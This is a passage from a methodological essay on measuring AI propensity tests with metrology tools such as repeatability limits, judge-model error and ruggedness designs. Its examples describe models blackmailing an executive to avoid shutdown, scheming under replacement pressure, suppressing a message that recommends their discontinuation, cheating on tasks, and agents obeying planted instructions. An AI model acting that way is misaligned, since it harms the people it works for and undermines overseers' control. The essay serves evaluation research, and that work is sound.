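Setting the temperature to zero can also change the measurand. If a company runs its bookkeeping assistant at temperature 1, a deception rate measured at zero describes a configuration no customer uses. It is better to keep the product's settings and measure the randomness.

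### How far a result moves between repeats

Most researchers run an agent once per task and report the share of successes, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. With only one run per task, a reported improvement from 31% to 33% could be due to luck alone.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested whether agents deliver what a user needs when the instructions leave part of it out. Each of their 64 tasks has five fixed requirements, and a program checks how many the agent's work meets, so no judge model adds noise. They repeated the whole evaluation three times for two models. The table gives the mean score, in percent of requirements met, and the standard deviation between repeats.

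| Condition | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions, first attempt | 44.7 ± 2.7 | 64.8 ± 1.3 |
| Incomplete instructions, fourth attempt | 56.1 ± 3.5 | 77.1 ± 2.7 |
| Complete instructions, first attempt | 85.2 ± 1.0 | 93.5 ± 1.6 |
| Agent told to follow incomplete instructions literally, first attempt | 27.8 ± 3.0 | 45.4 ± 4.3 |

The main finding holds despite the variation between repeats. Incomplete instructions lowered the two models' first-attempt scores by 40.5 and 28.6 points, many times that variation. Some smaller differences can't be distinguished from it. Testing laboratories use a repeatability limit, which is 2.8 times the repeatability standard deviation. Two results from the same laboratory on the same item should differ by more than this only about one time in twenty. For a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the limit is 7.6 points. The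 two best first-attempt scores with incomplete instructions, among the twelve models tested, were 69.4 and 68.8, only 0.6 points apart. Liu and colleagues' headline score for DeepSeek in the literal condition, 50.3, is nearly five points above the mean of the repeats.

They also separately checked the simulated user in their tasks, another language model whose messages could differ between runs. They regenerated 30 of its messages five times each and read all 150 new messages by hand. Of these, 96% conveyed exactly the information that the simulated user was supposed to have. An evaluator could check the manager's emails in the bookkeeping test in the same way.

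An overall score can stay steady while results for individual scenarios vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, 15 passed a formal check every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results. A deception rate that stays near 7% could likewise come from different scenarios each time. This matters little to a customer who wants only the rate, but a developer who wants to know which scenarios produce deception would need far more runs.

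Results can also look stable because a test divides its cases into very small categories. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 agent-safety cases three times across 30 risk categories, an average of two cases per category. In 27 categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. If every category had exactly two cases and every outcome were a coin toss, about 22 categories would still vary by at most one. Better evidence of stability is that 16 categories had the same count in all three runs, compared with about five expected from coin tosses.

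### The third joint testing exercise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint exercises. The latest and largest, published in January 2026, had participants from eight countries and the European Commission. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say the exercise was meant to study testing methods, so the models are anonymous and their scores are secondary. It had two strands, each of which provides information the other left out.

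Singapore led the strand on fraud and leakage of sensitive information, which comes close to a propensity test. In some tasks, the user asks an agent to do something plainly harmful. In others, the user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction, for instance to send the user's private data to a stranger. In the rest, the request is also harmless, but an agent could handle it carelessly, for example by posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. Agent models A and B each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two judge models, C and D, then marked every transcript as a pass or a fail. Averaged over languages, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%.

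Each combination of model and language had a single run, so these results can't show repeatability. However, with 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, chance alone can give the rate a standard deviation of at most 4 points between runs. In a side experiment, South Korea's institute ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant differences, with either judge model as scorer.

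The strand provides much more evidence on scoring. Depending on the language, Judge C disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36% of cases and Judge D in 23 to 41%. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% for Judge C and 28% for Judge D. These ranges may understate the disagreement. The Australian appendix puts Judge D's disagreement in Mandarin at 45% for fraud and 65% for leakage, both above the reported maximum of 41%. The ranges also leave out transcripts that people found impossible to assess.

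In most languages the judges were more lenient than people were. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. People failed these agents for complying in part, while some judges passed them because the task was unfinished. One judge wrote in its explanation that the agent had started the task, but still gave the verdict "outright refusal".

The Japanese appendix shows how such errors can disappear from a summary. It compares one judge with human annotators on the English tasks. The percentages it gives for one of the agent models convert to the following numbers of passes.

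| Type of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

Both columns give an overall pass rate of 56%, although the judge and the people disagreed on at least 30 tasks. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have found no errors in the judge, because the errors cancelled out. They would no longer cancel with a different mixture of tasks.

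Treating the human verdicts as correct is itself an approximation. Annotators disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked every transcript as a pass or a fail, while others readily marked transcripts as impossible to assess. For the 25 harmless tasks that need care, the Japanese appendix gives Model B's English pass rate as 28% (seven tasks), while the Australian appendix gives 12% (three tasks). The two teams presumably read the same transcripts, since the strand had only one run per language.

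For Telugu, a second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, and they settled differences by discussion where they could. This probably produces better labels, but it doesn't show how often two people would disagree if they worked independently. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of a judge's 23% disagreement is the judge's error and how much comes from vague criteria. In metrology, this vagueness is part of definitional uncertainty, which a better judge wouldn't remove.

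Unlike the other strand, the cybersecurity strand, led by UK AISI, included repeats. Two open models, E and F, attempted each hacking puzzle from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), ten times. This is a capability test, and solving a puzzle yields a secret string that a program can check, so scoring adds almost no noise. Outcomes still varied between attempts. Model F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, as did Model E for 49% of them. If each task had been run only once, the list of tasks each model could solve would have depended partly on chance.

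The uncertainty of the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, roughly as the design effect predicts for repeated attempts at the same tasks. But five attempts aren't always enough. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, it nearly always won't appear in five attempts at a scenario.

The institutes also varied the settings one at a time and analysed the results with a hierarchical version of the beta-binomial model. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect.

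- **Temperature** affected one model. At 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode was 39% lower than at 0.55, while Model F hardly changed. (The report's summary of findings and UK AISI's page both swap the two models, but the detailed analysis supports this version.) A likely reason is that Model F's other settings restricted it to the 64 most probable tokens, which limits what a high temperature can do. The same temperature is therefore not the same condition for two models.
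- **Prompts** that asked for more structured reasoning had no significant effect in the statistical analysis. The averages did fall on Intercode, from 67.5% to 62.0 and 62.8% for Model E, and from 56.5% to 55.6 and 50.8% for Model F.
- **Tools** also made no significant difference to success. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. But they used far more text to do it, 13 times as much for Model E on Intercode and 120 times as much for Model F.

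These were mild changes to a capability test, so they don't show that wording doesn't matter in propensity tests, where changes to a scenario can have large effects.

Two of the tasks were faulty, and only reading the transcripts revealed why attempts at them failed. Both models failed Intercode's task 7 on all ten attempts because the agent couldn't download a file it needed. The testers could open the same file in an ordinary browser, so the cause was probably the virtual machine. Although the result was perfectly repeatable, the testers could learn little about the models from it. In task 79, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

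### Scoring the same material again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested whether a judge model gives the same verdict each time. Two small OpenAI models had to say which of two answers to a question was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. The flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but the medians were only 4 and 6%, because most questions were stable and a minority were very unstable. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, and the worst reached 56%. (A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.)

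At temperature zero, the average flip rate dropped to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and to the way servers group requests, but did not test this. The order of the answers might also explain some of them. The main experiment shuffled the two answers between trials, and one of the judges favoured whichever came first. If the temperature-zero trials shuffled them too, a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would still change its preferred answer half the time. One question did have a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero.

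The 13.6% is also a poor estimate for scoring deception, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, whereas the judge in a propensity test compares one transcript with written criteria. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for conversations that include images, is closer to that task. When its judge scored identical outputs three times, most models' safety scores barely changed. The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of how many borderline cases each included.

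Random flips affect the overall rate less than they affect individual verdicts. Suppose that 20 of 200 bookkeeping transcripts are so ambiguous that the judge is equally likely to score them as deceptive or not, and that the other 180 always get the same score. If the laboratory rescored the whole set many times, the deception rate would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. That is tolerable if the customer only wants the rate, but the laboratory could not defend its verdict on any of those 20 transcripts.

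Averaging repeated scores does less to remove the effect of changes to the judge's instructions. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both prompts on ten questions with each of two judge models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Given the same prompt, the two models agreed on the majority verdict for 22 of 29 questions. An evaluator who edits the judge's prompt between two tests, even to tidy the wording, should rescore the old transcripts with the new prompt before comparing the rates.

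Yagubyan recommends a majority vote over repeated verdicts, and found that 11 trials were enough, on average, to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. A majority vote works when the judge is usually right, but if the judge gets a certain kind of transcript wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent verdicts will be wrong about 75% of the time.

### A repeatable scorer can be wrong

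Thomson, a researcher on the MATS training programme, built Prism, a set of AI agents that run experiments on evaluations. One experiment examined Agentic Misalignment, a blackmail test. The model under test manages email at a company and learns that an executive intends to shut it down and is having an affair. The test's own scorer is a judge model that looks for a message to the executive threatening to reveal the affair.

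Prism collected 120 transcripts from GPT-4.1, 40 under each of three slightly different sets of instructions. In 72 of them, the model pressured the executive directly. In another 39, it pressured him only through other people, for example by urging a colleague to use the risk to the executive's marriage against him. The scorer flagged all 72 direct cases and none of the 39 indirect ones. Rescoring would probably not reveal the problem, because the scorer applied its criteria consistently.

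The omission also made the altered instructions look like an improvement. The scorer's blackmail rate was 72% under the original instructions and 55% and 57% under the two altered versions, but Prism's broader classifier found the model using the affair as leverage in 85 to 90% of transcripts under all three. The shift from direct to indirect pressure was not statistically significant in this batch after correction for multiple comparisons, but Prism found a significant shift after a larger change to the instructions.

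AI agents carried out the whole investigation, and one of them seems to have produced the labels the report calls human. Humans should check the 39 indirect cases before anyone relies on the exact number. Still, occasional labelling errors are unlikely to produce a split of 72 out of 72 against 0 out of 39.

Whether the scorer made 39 errors depends on the measurand. The scorer was right if the measurand is "how often the model threatens the executive", but it missed about a third of the cases if the measurand is "how often the model uses the affair to avoid being shut down". Most readers of a blackmail rate would assume the second, broader meaning.

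The same problem affects capability tests. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures. Repeating the test, however many times, would not show which estimate a customer should use. METR didn't consider the figures robust, but publishing all three showed how much the scoring decision affected the result.

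### Hosted models as unstable test items

A repeatability study assumes that the test item stays the same. Many leading AI models are available only as hosted services, and the company running the service can replace the model behind a name, edit the instructions it adds to every request, install a new safety filter or change the software that runs the model. If it does this without notice, the evaluator may unknowingly compare results from different items. Clause 7.4 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to identify test items unambiguously and protect their integrity, which an evaluator can't do alone for a hosted model.

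A laboratory can mostly solve the problem of a model changing between repeats if it can download the weights. It keeps its own copy, verifies with a checksum that the file hasn't changed, and records the version of the software that runs it. For a hosted model, it can ask the company for a dated version that will stay fixed, complete all repeats within a few days, and record when each run took place.

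The laboratory can also run a fixed set of control scenarios at the beginning and end of the test, much as a chemist measures a check standard. This detects only fairly large changes. If the deception rate on the control scenarios rises from 5% to 10%, comparing 200 runs at the beginning with 200 at the end will detect the change only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 430 runs each time.

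The judge is often a hosted model too, so a change in the control results could come from the judge or the tested model. Rescoring stored transcripts helps to show which. If the scores differ from the old ones, the judge has changed; otherwise, the change came from the tested model or its environment. Clause 7.7 already lists retesting retained items among its checks, and transcripts are unusually well suited to this because they don't decay.

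### What a laboratory could report today

An evaluator could produce all of the following figures with existing methods and without outside laboratories. The example column shows invented figures for a test with 40 scenarios, each run five times.

| Figure | How to obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability standard deviation | Ten complete repeats within a few days | 1.3 points |
| Repeatability limit | 2.8 times the standard deviation | 3.6 points |
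| Scenarios with mixed outcomes | Count over the ten repeats | 17 of 40 |
| Rescoring standard deviation | The judge scores one stored set ten times | 0.4 points |
| Judge's misses and false alarms | Compare with human labels, separately for deceptive and honest transcripts | Misses 3 of 30, flags 3 of 100 |
| Human disagreement | Two people label the same transcripts without conferring | 8 of 130 |
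| Stability of the model | Control scenarios at the start and end | 9 and 11 of 200 |

The laboratory should report the judge's misses and false alarms as counts, because a single measure of agreement can make a judge look worse or better than it is. Prism's classifier for any use of leverage agreed with a second AI scorer on about 109 of 120 transcripts, but its kappa was only 0.39. Kappa was low because nearly every transcript was positive, so two scorers guessing at the same rates would have agreed 85% of the time. When nearly every transcript is honest, simple percentage agreement makes a useless judge look good.

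Checking for misses takes the most work. If the judge flags 14 of 200 transcripts, people can read all 14 in an afternoon, but any misses are among the other 186. Even if people read 100 of those and find no deception, the judge could still be missing it in up to about 3% of the transcripts it doesn't flag, which is large compared with the measured rate of 7%. For a rare behaviour, the laboratory will probably need to collect extra deceptive transcripts from other tests to estimate the miss rate at all.

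The repeatability limit applies only to another result from the same laboratory, on the same scenarios, with the same judge. It covers little more than the sampling line of the uncertainty budget, and leaves out faults that affect every run and gaps in the scoring criteria. *AgentS4D* (2026), a study of unsafe actions by workplace agents, by contrast calculates its intervals by resampling tasks, and notes that they reflect the choice of tasks and not variation between repeated runs. A rate followed by "plus or minus 2 points" could describe either kind of variation, so a laboratory has to say what it repeated and what it kept the same.

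## Changing the test conditions on purpose

Repeating a test shows how much its result varies when the laboratory keeps every condition the same. In ordinary use, the conditions drift. A new analyst might leave a test strip for 18 minutes instead of 15, or an evaluator might tidy the wording of an email in a scenario. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore lists deliberately changing the conditions as one of its validation techniques, and chemists have a standard way to do this, called a ruggedness test.

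Several groups have run similar experiments on propensity tests and found some very large effects. These are hard to interpret, because a rate that jumps when the conditions change could come from a bad test or from a model that really behaves differently in different situations.

### Seven factors in eight runs

In a ruggedness test, a laboratory lists the conditions most likely to vary in daily work and makes a small change to each. *Optimization of Methodology for Simultaneous Quantification of Trigonelline, 5‑Caffeoylquinic Acid, and Caffeine* describes a test of this kind on a method for analysing coffee, in which chemists changed seven conditions. For example, they raised the column temperature from 40 to 42 °C, increased the flow rate by a tenth, and switched chemical suppliers.

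The obvious plan is to change one condition at a time. That takes eight runs: one with no changes and seven with one change each. But each effect then depends on only two of the runs. A design usually credited to the American statistician W. J. Youden also takes eight runs and gets far more out of them by changing several conditions at once. Each of the seven factors has its normal setting in four runs and its changed setting in the other four. In the four runs with a changed temperature, every other factor has its changed setting exactly twice, and the same holds in the four runs with a normal temperature. The other factors' effects therefore cancel when the chemist calculates

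effect of a factor = average of the four results with the changed setting − average of the four results with the normal setting

All eight runs contribute to all seven estimates.

The chemist then has to decide which effects are more than noise. In *Fatty Acids in Dry Beans (Phaseolus vulgaris L.)*, chemists applied the design to sample mass, heating system, chromatographic equipment and four other factors. They judged that a factor may affect the results if its effect is larger than SD × √2, where SD is the method's standard deviation. An average of four results has a standard deviation of SD/2, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of SD/√2. The threshold is twice that. Chance alone would produce a larger difference only about one time in twenty. The test showed a significant decrease in two of the fatty acids.

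Finally, the laboratory sets limits on the factors that affect the result. If a two-degree difference changes the result, the written method might require 40 °C plus or minus half a degree. Otherwise, the laboratory doesn't need an oven with tighter temperature control.

According to *Micellar Electrokinetic Chromatographic Study of the Separation of an Aromatase Inhibitor*, the United States Pharmacopeia uses "ruggedness" for changes outside the written method, such as a different day, instrument or laboratory, and "robustness" for small changes to the method's settings. Some chemists treat the words as synonyms and vary both kinds of condition in the same test.

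### A ruggedness test of the bookkeeping scenario

The same design works for a propensity test if each of the chemist's runs becomes a batch of model runs. In this invented example, the evaluator runs eight batches of 200. The judge model marks 27, 13, 24, 16, 12, 29, 25 and 14 runs as deceptive in batches 1 to 8. Batch 8 follows the written procedure throughout, and its 14 deceptive runs give the 7% seen earlier.

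| Factor | Written procedure | Changed setting | Batches with the change | Effect on the rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Five o'clock | Four o'clock | 1, 2, 3, 5 | −1.0 |
| Gap in the ledger | 4,000 euros | 4,400 euros | 2, 5, 6, 7 | −0.25 |
| Wholesaler's name | Original | Another | 1, 4, 5, 6 | +1.0 |
| Manager's question | "Do the accounts balance?" | "Can you confirm that the accounts balance?" | 1, 3, 6, 7 | +6.25 |
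| Irrelevant emails | 10 | 20 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | +0.5 |
| Order of the files | By date | Alphabetical | 1, 2, 4, 7 | +0.25 |
| Judge model | Current version | Next version | 3, 4, 5, 7 | −0.75 |

At the overall rate of 10%, sampling alone gives a batch of 200 runs a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the threshold is 3.0 points. Only changing the manager's question has an effect larger than that, raising the rate from 6.9% to 13.1%. If the evaluator had used the same 1,600 runs to change one factor at a time, the threshold would have been 6 points, and the evaluator could easily have missed the effect.

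Using so few batches can make the combined effect of two factors look like the effect of a third. Batches 1, 3, 6 and 7, which have the new question, are exactly the batches in which either the deadline or the gap has changed but not both. If those two factors affect the model differently in combination than separately, the difference will look like an effect of the question. Chemists usually accept this risk, because the combined effects of very small changes tend to be even smaller. That assumption is riskier with language models, so an evaluator should confirm any important effect with a new comparison that changes only that factor.

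An evaluator who suspects that factors have combined effects could vary fewer of them. *Validation of a Method for Cylindrospermopsin Determination in Vegetables*, a study of a toxin in lettuce, varied only three factors, so its eight combinations covered every possibility.

For tests that give a yes or a no, changing several conditions at once takes less work. In *Validation of a lateral flow assay for the qualitative detection*, chemists tested 40 mussel and 40 scallop samples twice for another toxin. Between rounds they changed the analyst, temperature, reagents, waiting time and day, and then they compared the proportions of positives. If the result holds, the laboratory has covered all the conditions together, but if it doesn't, the laboratory can't tell which condition caused the difference. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the proportions, so it helps to count agreements sample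 by sample, as these chemists also did.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

The nearest equivalent for propensity tests is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It measures "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that people would disapprove of. It uses 11 test environments built from six basic scenarios. In one environment, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can discard a genuine security alert.

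With a few exceptions, every environment contains the same 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model that misbehaves in order to achieve something:

- whether the model has a stated goal;
- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want;
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement;
- whether people will review its actions;
- whether the unsanctioned action would work;
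- whether the model's reasoning is private.

Three of the six non-strategic factors are instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour, acting independently and how to reason. The other three are the amount of irrelevant content, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

For each run, Järviniemi and colleagues drew the setting of every factor at random, independently of the others. Over many runs this does the same job as Youden's balanced design. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the most capable of which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Then they fitted this equation:

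log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = baseline for the model and environment + effect of factor 1 + … + effect of factor 12

The equation gives each effect as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that a change doubles the odds, p/(1 − p). This raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%. The new question in the bookkeeping example has an odds ratio of about 2. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four points.

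The four factors with the largest effects were stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to do what people would disapprove of, and instructions to act independently or to consult people. Where stated goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect on a model in an environment, they raised the rate in 92% of cases. Whether the action would work had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences. However, the cue about whether it would work was often subtle, while goal conflicts took up whole paragraphs.

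For a laboratory, the most useful results are those where a change had little effect. Tag names made almost no difference, and neither did small changes in how the user worded the instructions. These changes are like running a column two degrees too warm, and on this evidence many of them don't need tight limits. A stated goal is a much bigger change than any chemist would include in a ruggedness test, and is closer to testing a different water sample.

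Irrelevant content was an exception among the apparently harmless factors. More of it raised unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. A ruggedness test on one model therefore can't show which conditions matter for another. Water samples differ too, but a chemist can usually predict from a sample's composition whether it will cause problems.

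Järviniemi and colleagues also sorted the models into four groups by capability. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation in behaviour, with most models between 30 and 70%, and this share showed no clear trend with capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this difference came from a single environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's newest models almost always sent it unless there was a goal conflict. The researchers read the transcripts and found that these models had often asked the user for clarification instead, which could be sensible. When the researchers excluded the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, while the effects of most other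 factors hardly changed.

Two weaknesses affect the whole study. In a check on a few combinations of model and environment, the equation captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, even after the researchers added factors specific to each environment. The equation also treats effects as additive, but the researchers tested only a few combined effects, none of which were significant.

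The other weakness is that the first versions of the environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This can create false effects. If an evaluator adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because the evaluator tuned the scenario with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this danger by trying out their modifications on randomly chosen factor settings and models. They still doubt that the results carry over to more natural situations.

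### Goals, pressure and an untested judge

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the people in charge don't share. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, by Hopman and colleagues, separated models' propensity to scheme from their capability to do so, but used only a few scenarios. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tried to do this at a larger scale, with 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task and a set of software tools. They tested each scenario with a long-term goal for the agent, with pressure (such as a warning that failure would lead to its replacement), with both, and with neither. This lets them distinguish the effect of each factor alone from the effect of the two together.

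When the models were given no goal and put under no pressure, the judge marked 22 to 32% of runs as scheming, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rate to 74 to 81% in the four models for which Ruan and colleagues report it, and adding pressure made little difference.

The direction agrees with what Järviniemi and colleagues found, but the sizes are doubtful. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a version that included the goal and a hint to pursue it. That selection makes all the rates higher than they would be in unselected scenarios. It probably also exaggerates the fall when the goal is absent, for the same reason as in the threat example.

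The judge is a bigger problem. On transcripts that people had labelled, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and its precision (the share of its "scheming" verdicts that were right) were both 83.03%. With no misses and some false alarms, the two percentages can be equal only if the judge flagged every transcript in the sample, including all the honest ones. It must have cleared some transcripts in the main experiment, because the lowest rates there were 22%, but nobody knows how many honest ones it flagged. Any of the 22 to 32% could be false alarms. The false-alarm rate could also rise when the scenario includes a long-term goal, because pursuing such a goal is one of the judge's criteria.

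Changing a condition can change the scorer's errors as well as the model's behaviour. In the blackmail test that Prism examined, the scorer missed indirect pressure, which became more common under altered instructions. An evaluator who runs a ruggedness test needs human labels from both the normal and the changed settings.

### Scaffolds and questionnaires

A scaffold can also change behaviour, by different amounts in different models. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of system instructions. Two people who did not know which instructions the model had received then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user to check it.

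| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user verify the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The verification instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum and had no effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored highest without instructions, although its differences were not statistically significant. Each figure is an average of only 12 transcripts, the scaffolds contained no tools or memory, and the behaviour measured, helpful checking, is not an unwanted one. But the contrast for Claude is far too large to be chance. Llama is the best of the three models without instructions and Claude is the best with the verification instructions, so an evaluator cannot rank the models independently of their instructions.

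Questionnaires provide a clearer example of a flaw in a method. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They then reworded the items, changed a colon to a question mark, or reversed the answer scale so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Answers were acceptably consistent after the first two changes. Reversing the scale made them much less consistent, especially in two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This is a flaw because a measure of sexism shouldn't depend on which end of the scale comes first. Earlier research had found that reversing the scale makes little or no difference to people's answers.

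Jung and colleagues also compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The scores did not match the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Fixing the order of the answers would make these questionnaires more repeatable, but they would still predict a model's behaviour poorly, and a ruggedness test can't detect that kind of failure.

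### A poor method or a changeable model

The two readings of a large effect lead to different decisions. Suppose the deception rate in the bookkeeping test really doubles when the manager asks for confirmation. A critic can say that a rate that depends on one sentence reflects that sentence rather than the model. A defender can reply that the model lies more readily to people who seem to expect good news. If so, the test result shows a real tendency, which a test that gave 7% with or without the request would have missed.

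The critic has a good point about scenarios that evaluators have tuned to produce bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a model which resists shutdown in such a scenario may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or may be easy to steer into almost anything with a scenario written for the purpose. Comparing the same scenario with and without the threat can at least partly separate these explanations, which a single rate can't do, so they study changes in rates rather than the rates themselves. But the changes also depend on the choice of scenarios, as the email about computer chips showed.

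But the defender's reply can excuse any result. If two laboratories get 4% and 11%, each can say that its scenarios were slightly different and that the model responds to context, so no evidence could count against either laboratory's method.

What settles the matter is the measurand, provided that the evaluator writes it down before the test. The extra lead in water that has stood overnight is likewise an error if the measurand specifies running water, but the very thing to measure if it specifies the first litre of the morning. For a propensity test there are three main candidates:

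- **The rate in one fixed scenario.** Any departure from the script is an error, and a large effect of wording means that the script must fix the wording.
- **The average over a stated population of scenarios.** If managers in that population ask the question in different ways, the effect of wording is part of what the evaluator averages. It is an error only if the sample contains the wordings in the wrong proportions.
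- **The worst case.** The wording that produces the most deception is the answer, and the laboratory makes an error if it fails to find it.

The effect of reordering the answers on a scale is an error under all three, unless the product will present scales to the model. So is the effect of changing the judge model, since the judge is never part of the behaviour.

### The same data under three definitions

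The choice of measurand can change which of two models looks worse. Järviniemi and colleagues publish the number of runs and unsanctioned actions for every model in every environment. The table applies the three definitions to these counts for two of Anthropic's models.

| Measurand | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scenario: fails to send the email about computer chips | 59% | 7% |
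| Fixed scenario: suppresses a message recommending its discontinuation | 3% | 22% |
| Average, each of the 11 environments counted equally | 20% | 24% |
| Average, each of the 6 basic scenarios counted equally | 23% | 18% |
| Worst of the 11 environments | 89% | 78% |

Haiku looks far worse in one fixed scenario and far better in the other. Which model looks worse overall also depends on which of the two averages is used, although both use identical data. Three of the 11 environments are versions of one scenario and three are versions of another, so counting environments equally gives those two scenarios more weight. Neither set of weights is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues say that there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", and their statistical analysis uses weights between these two.

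Each row has the same problem. The researchers gave the model a stated goal in 89% of runs and a goal conflict in 75%, because they expected these to produce more of the behaviour. Companies that use these models presumably create goal conflicts much less often, and a sample with fewer conflicts would lower nearly all the rates. Suspicion of being tested may also affect the figures. In nearly half of the Haiku transcripts the researchers checked, the model at least considered that the situation might be artificial.

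A worst case is harder to measure than the last row suggests. The 89% is only a minimum, since a twelfth environment could produce more, and so could the least favourable factor settings within this one. Noise works in the other direction. If ten scenarios all have a true rate of 10% and the evaluator runs each 20 times, the highest observed rate will average about 21%. The remedy is to run the apparent worst scenario again and report only the new runs. (With 3,590 runs behind it, the 89% barely suffers from this.)

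### What the written method has to fix, sample or report

Each measurand suits a different customer. A company that sells one bookkeeping product with one set of instructions could reasonably ask for one fixed-scenario rate or a few. Someone comparing models for general use needs an average and an argument that the population resembles that use. A developer that fears a single disastrous act would care most about the worst case. The choice of measurand determines how the written method must treat each condition.

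| Condition | Fixed scenario | Average over a population | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the scenario | Fix it word for word | Describe the population and its weights, then draw from it | Search, and report how many versions the search covered |
| Names, dates, formatting | Fix them, and show that small slips do no harm | Vary them at random | Vary them during the search |
| Scaffold and sampling settings | Copy the product's | Sample those in use, or limit the claim to one | Report the ones included in the search |
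| Judge model and its criteria | Fix them | Fix them | Fix them, and have people read the worst transcripts |

Ruggedness testing is useful in all three cases. For a fixed scenario, it identifies which parts of the script need tight limits. For an average, it shows which conditions affect the result enough to be worth sampling. In a search for the worst case, it points to the factors that raise the rate. Because the effects differ between models, a laboratory that wants to use its method on any model should run the ruggedness test on models from several developers, and then check the important factors on each new model.

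There will still be some conditions that the evaluator can't fix or sample, and the evaluator has to name them in the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing the claim that a model is aligned with a claim that the model, under a named scaffold and in a named context, scored a certain amount on a named measure. They also allow "not measured" as an answer. For the bookkeeping test, the evaluator might report 7% for the original question and 13% for the request for confirmation, and add that they tried no other wordings or scaffolds.

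## Testing models whose behaviour is already known

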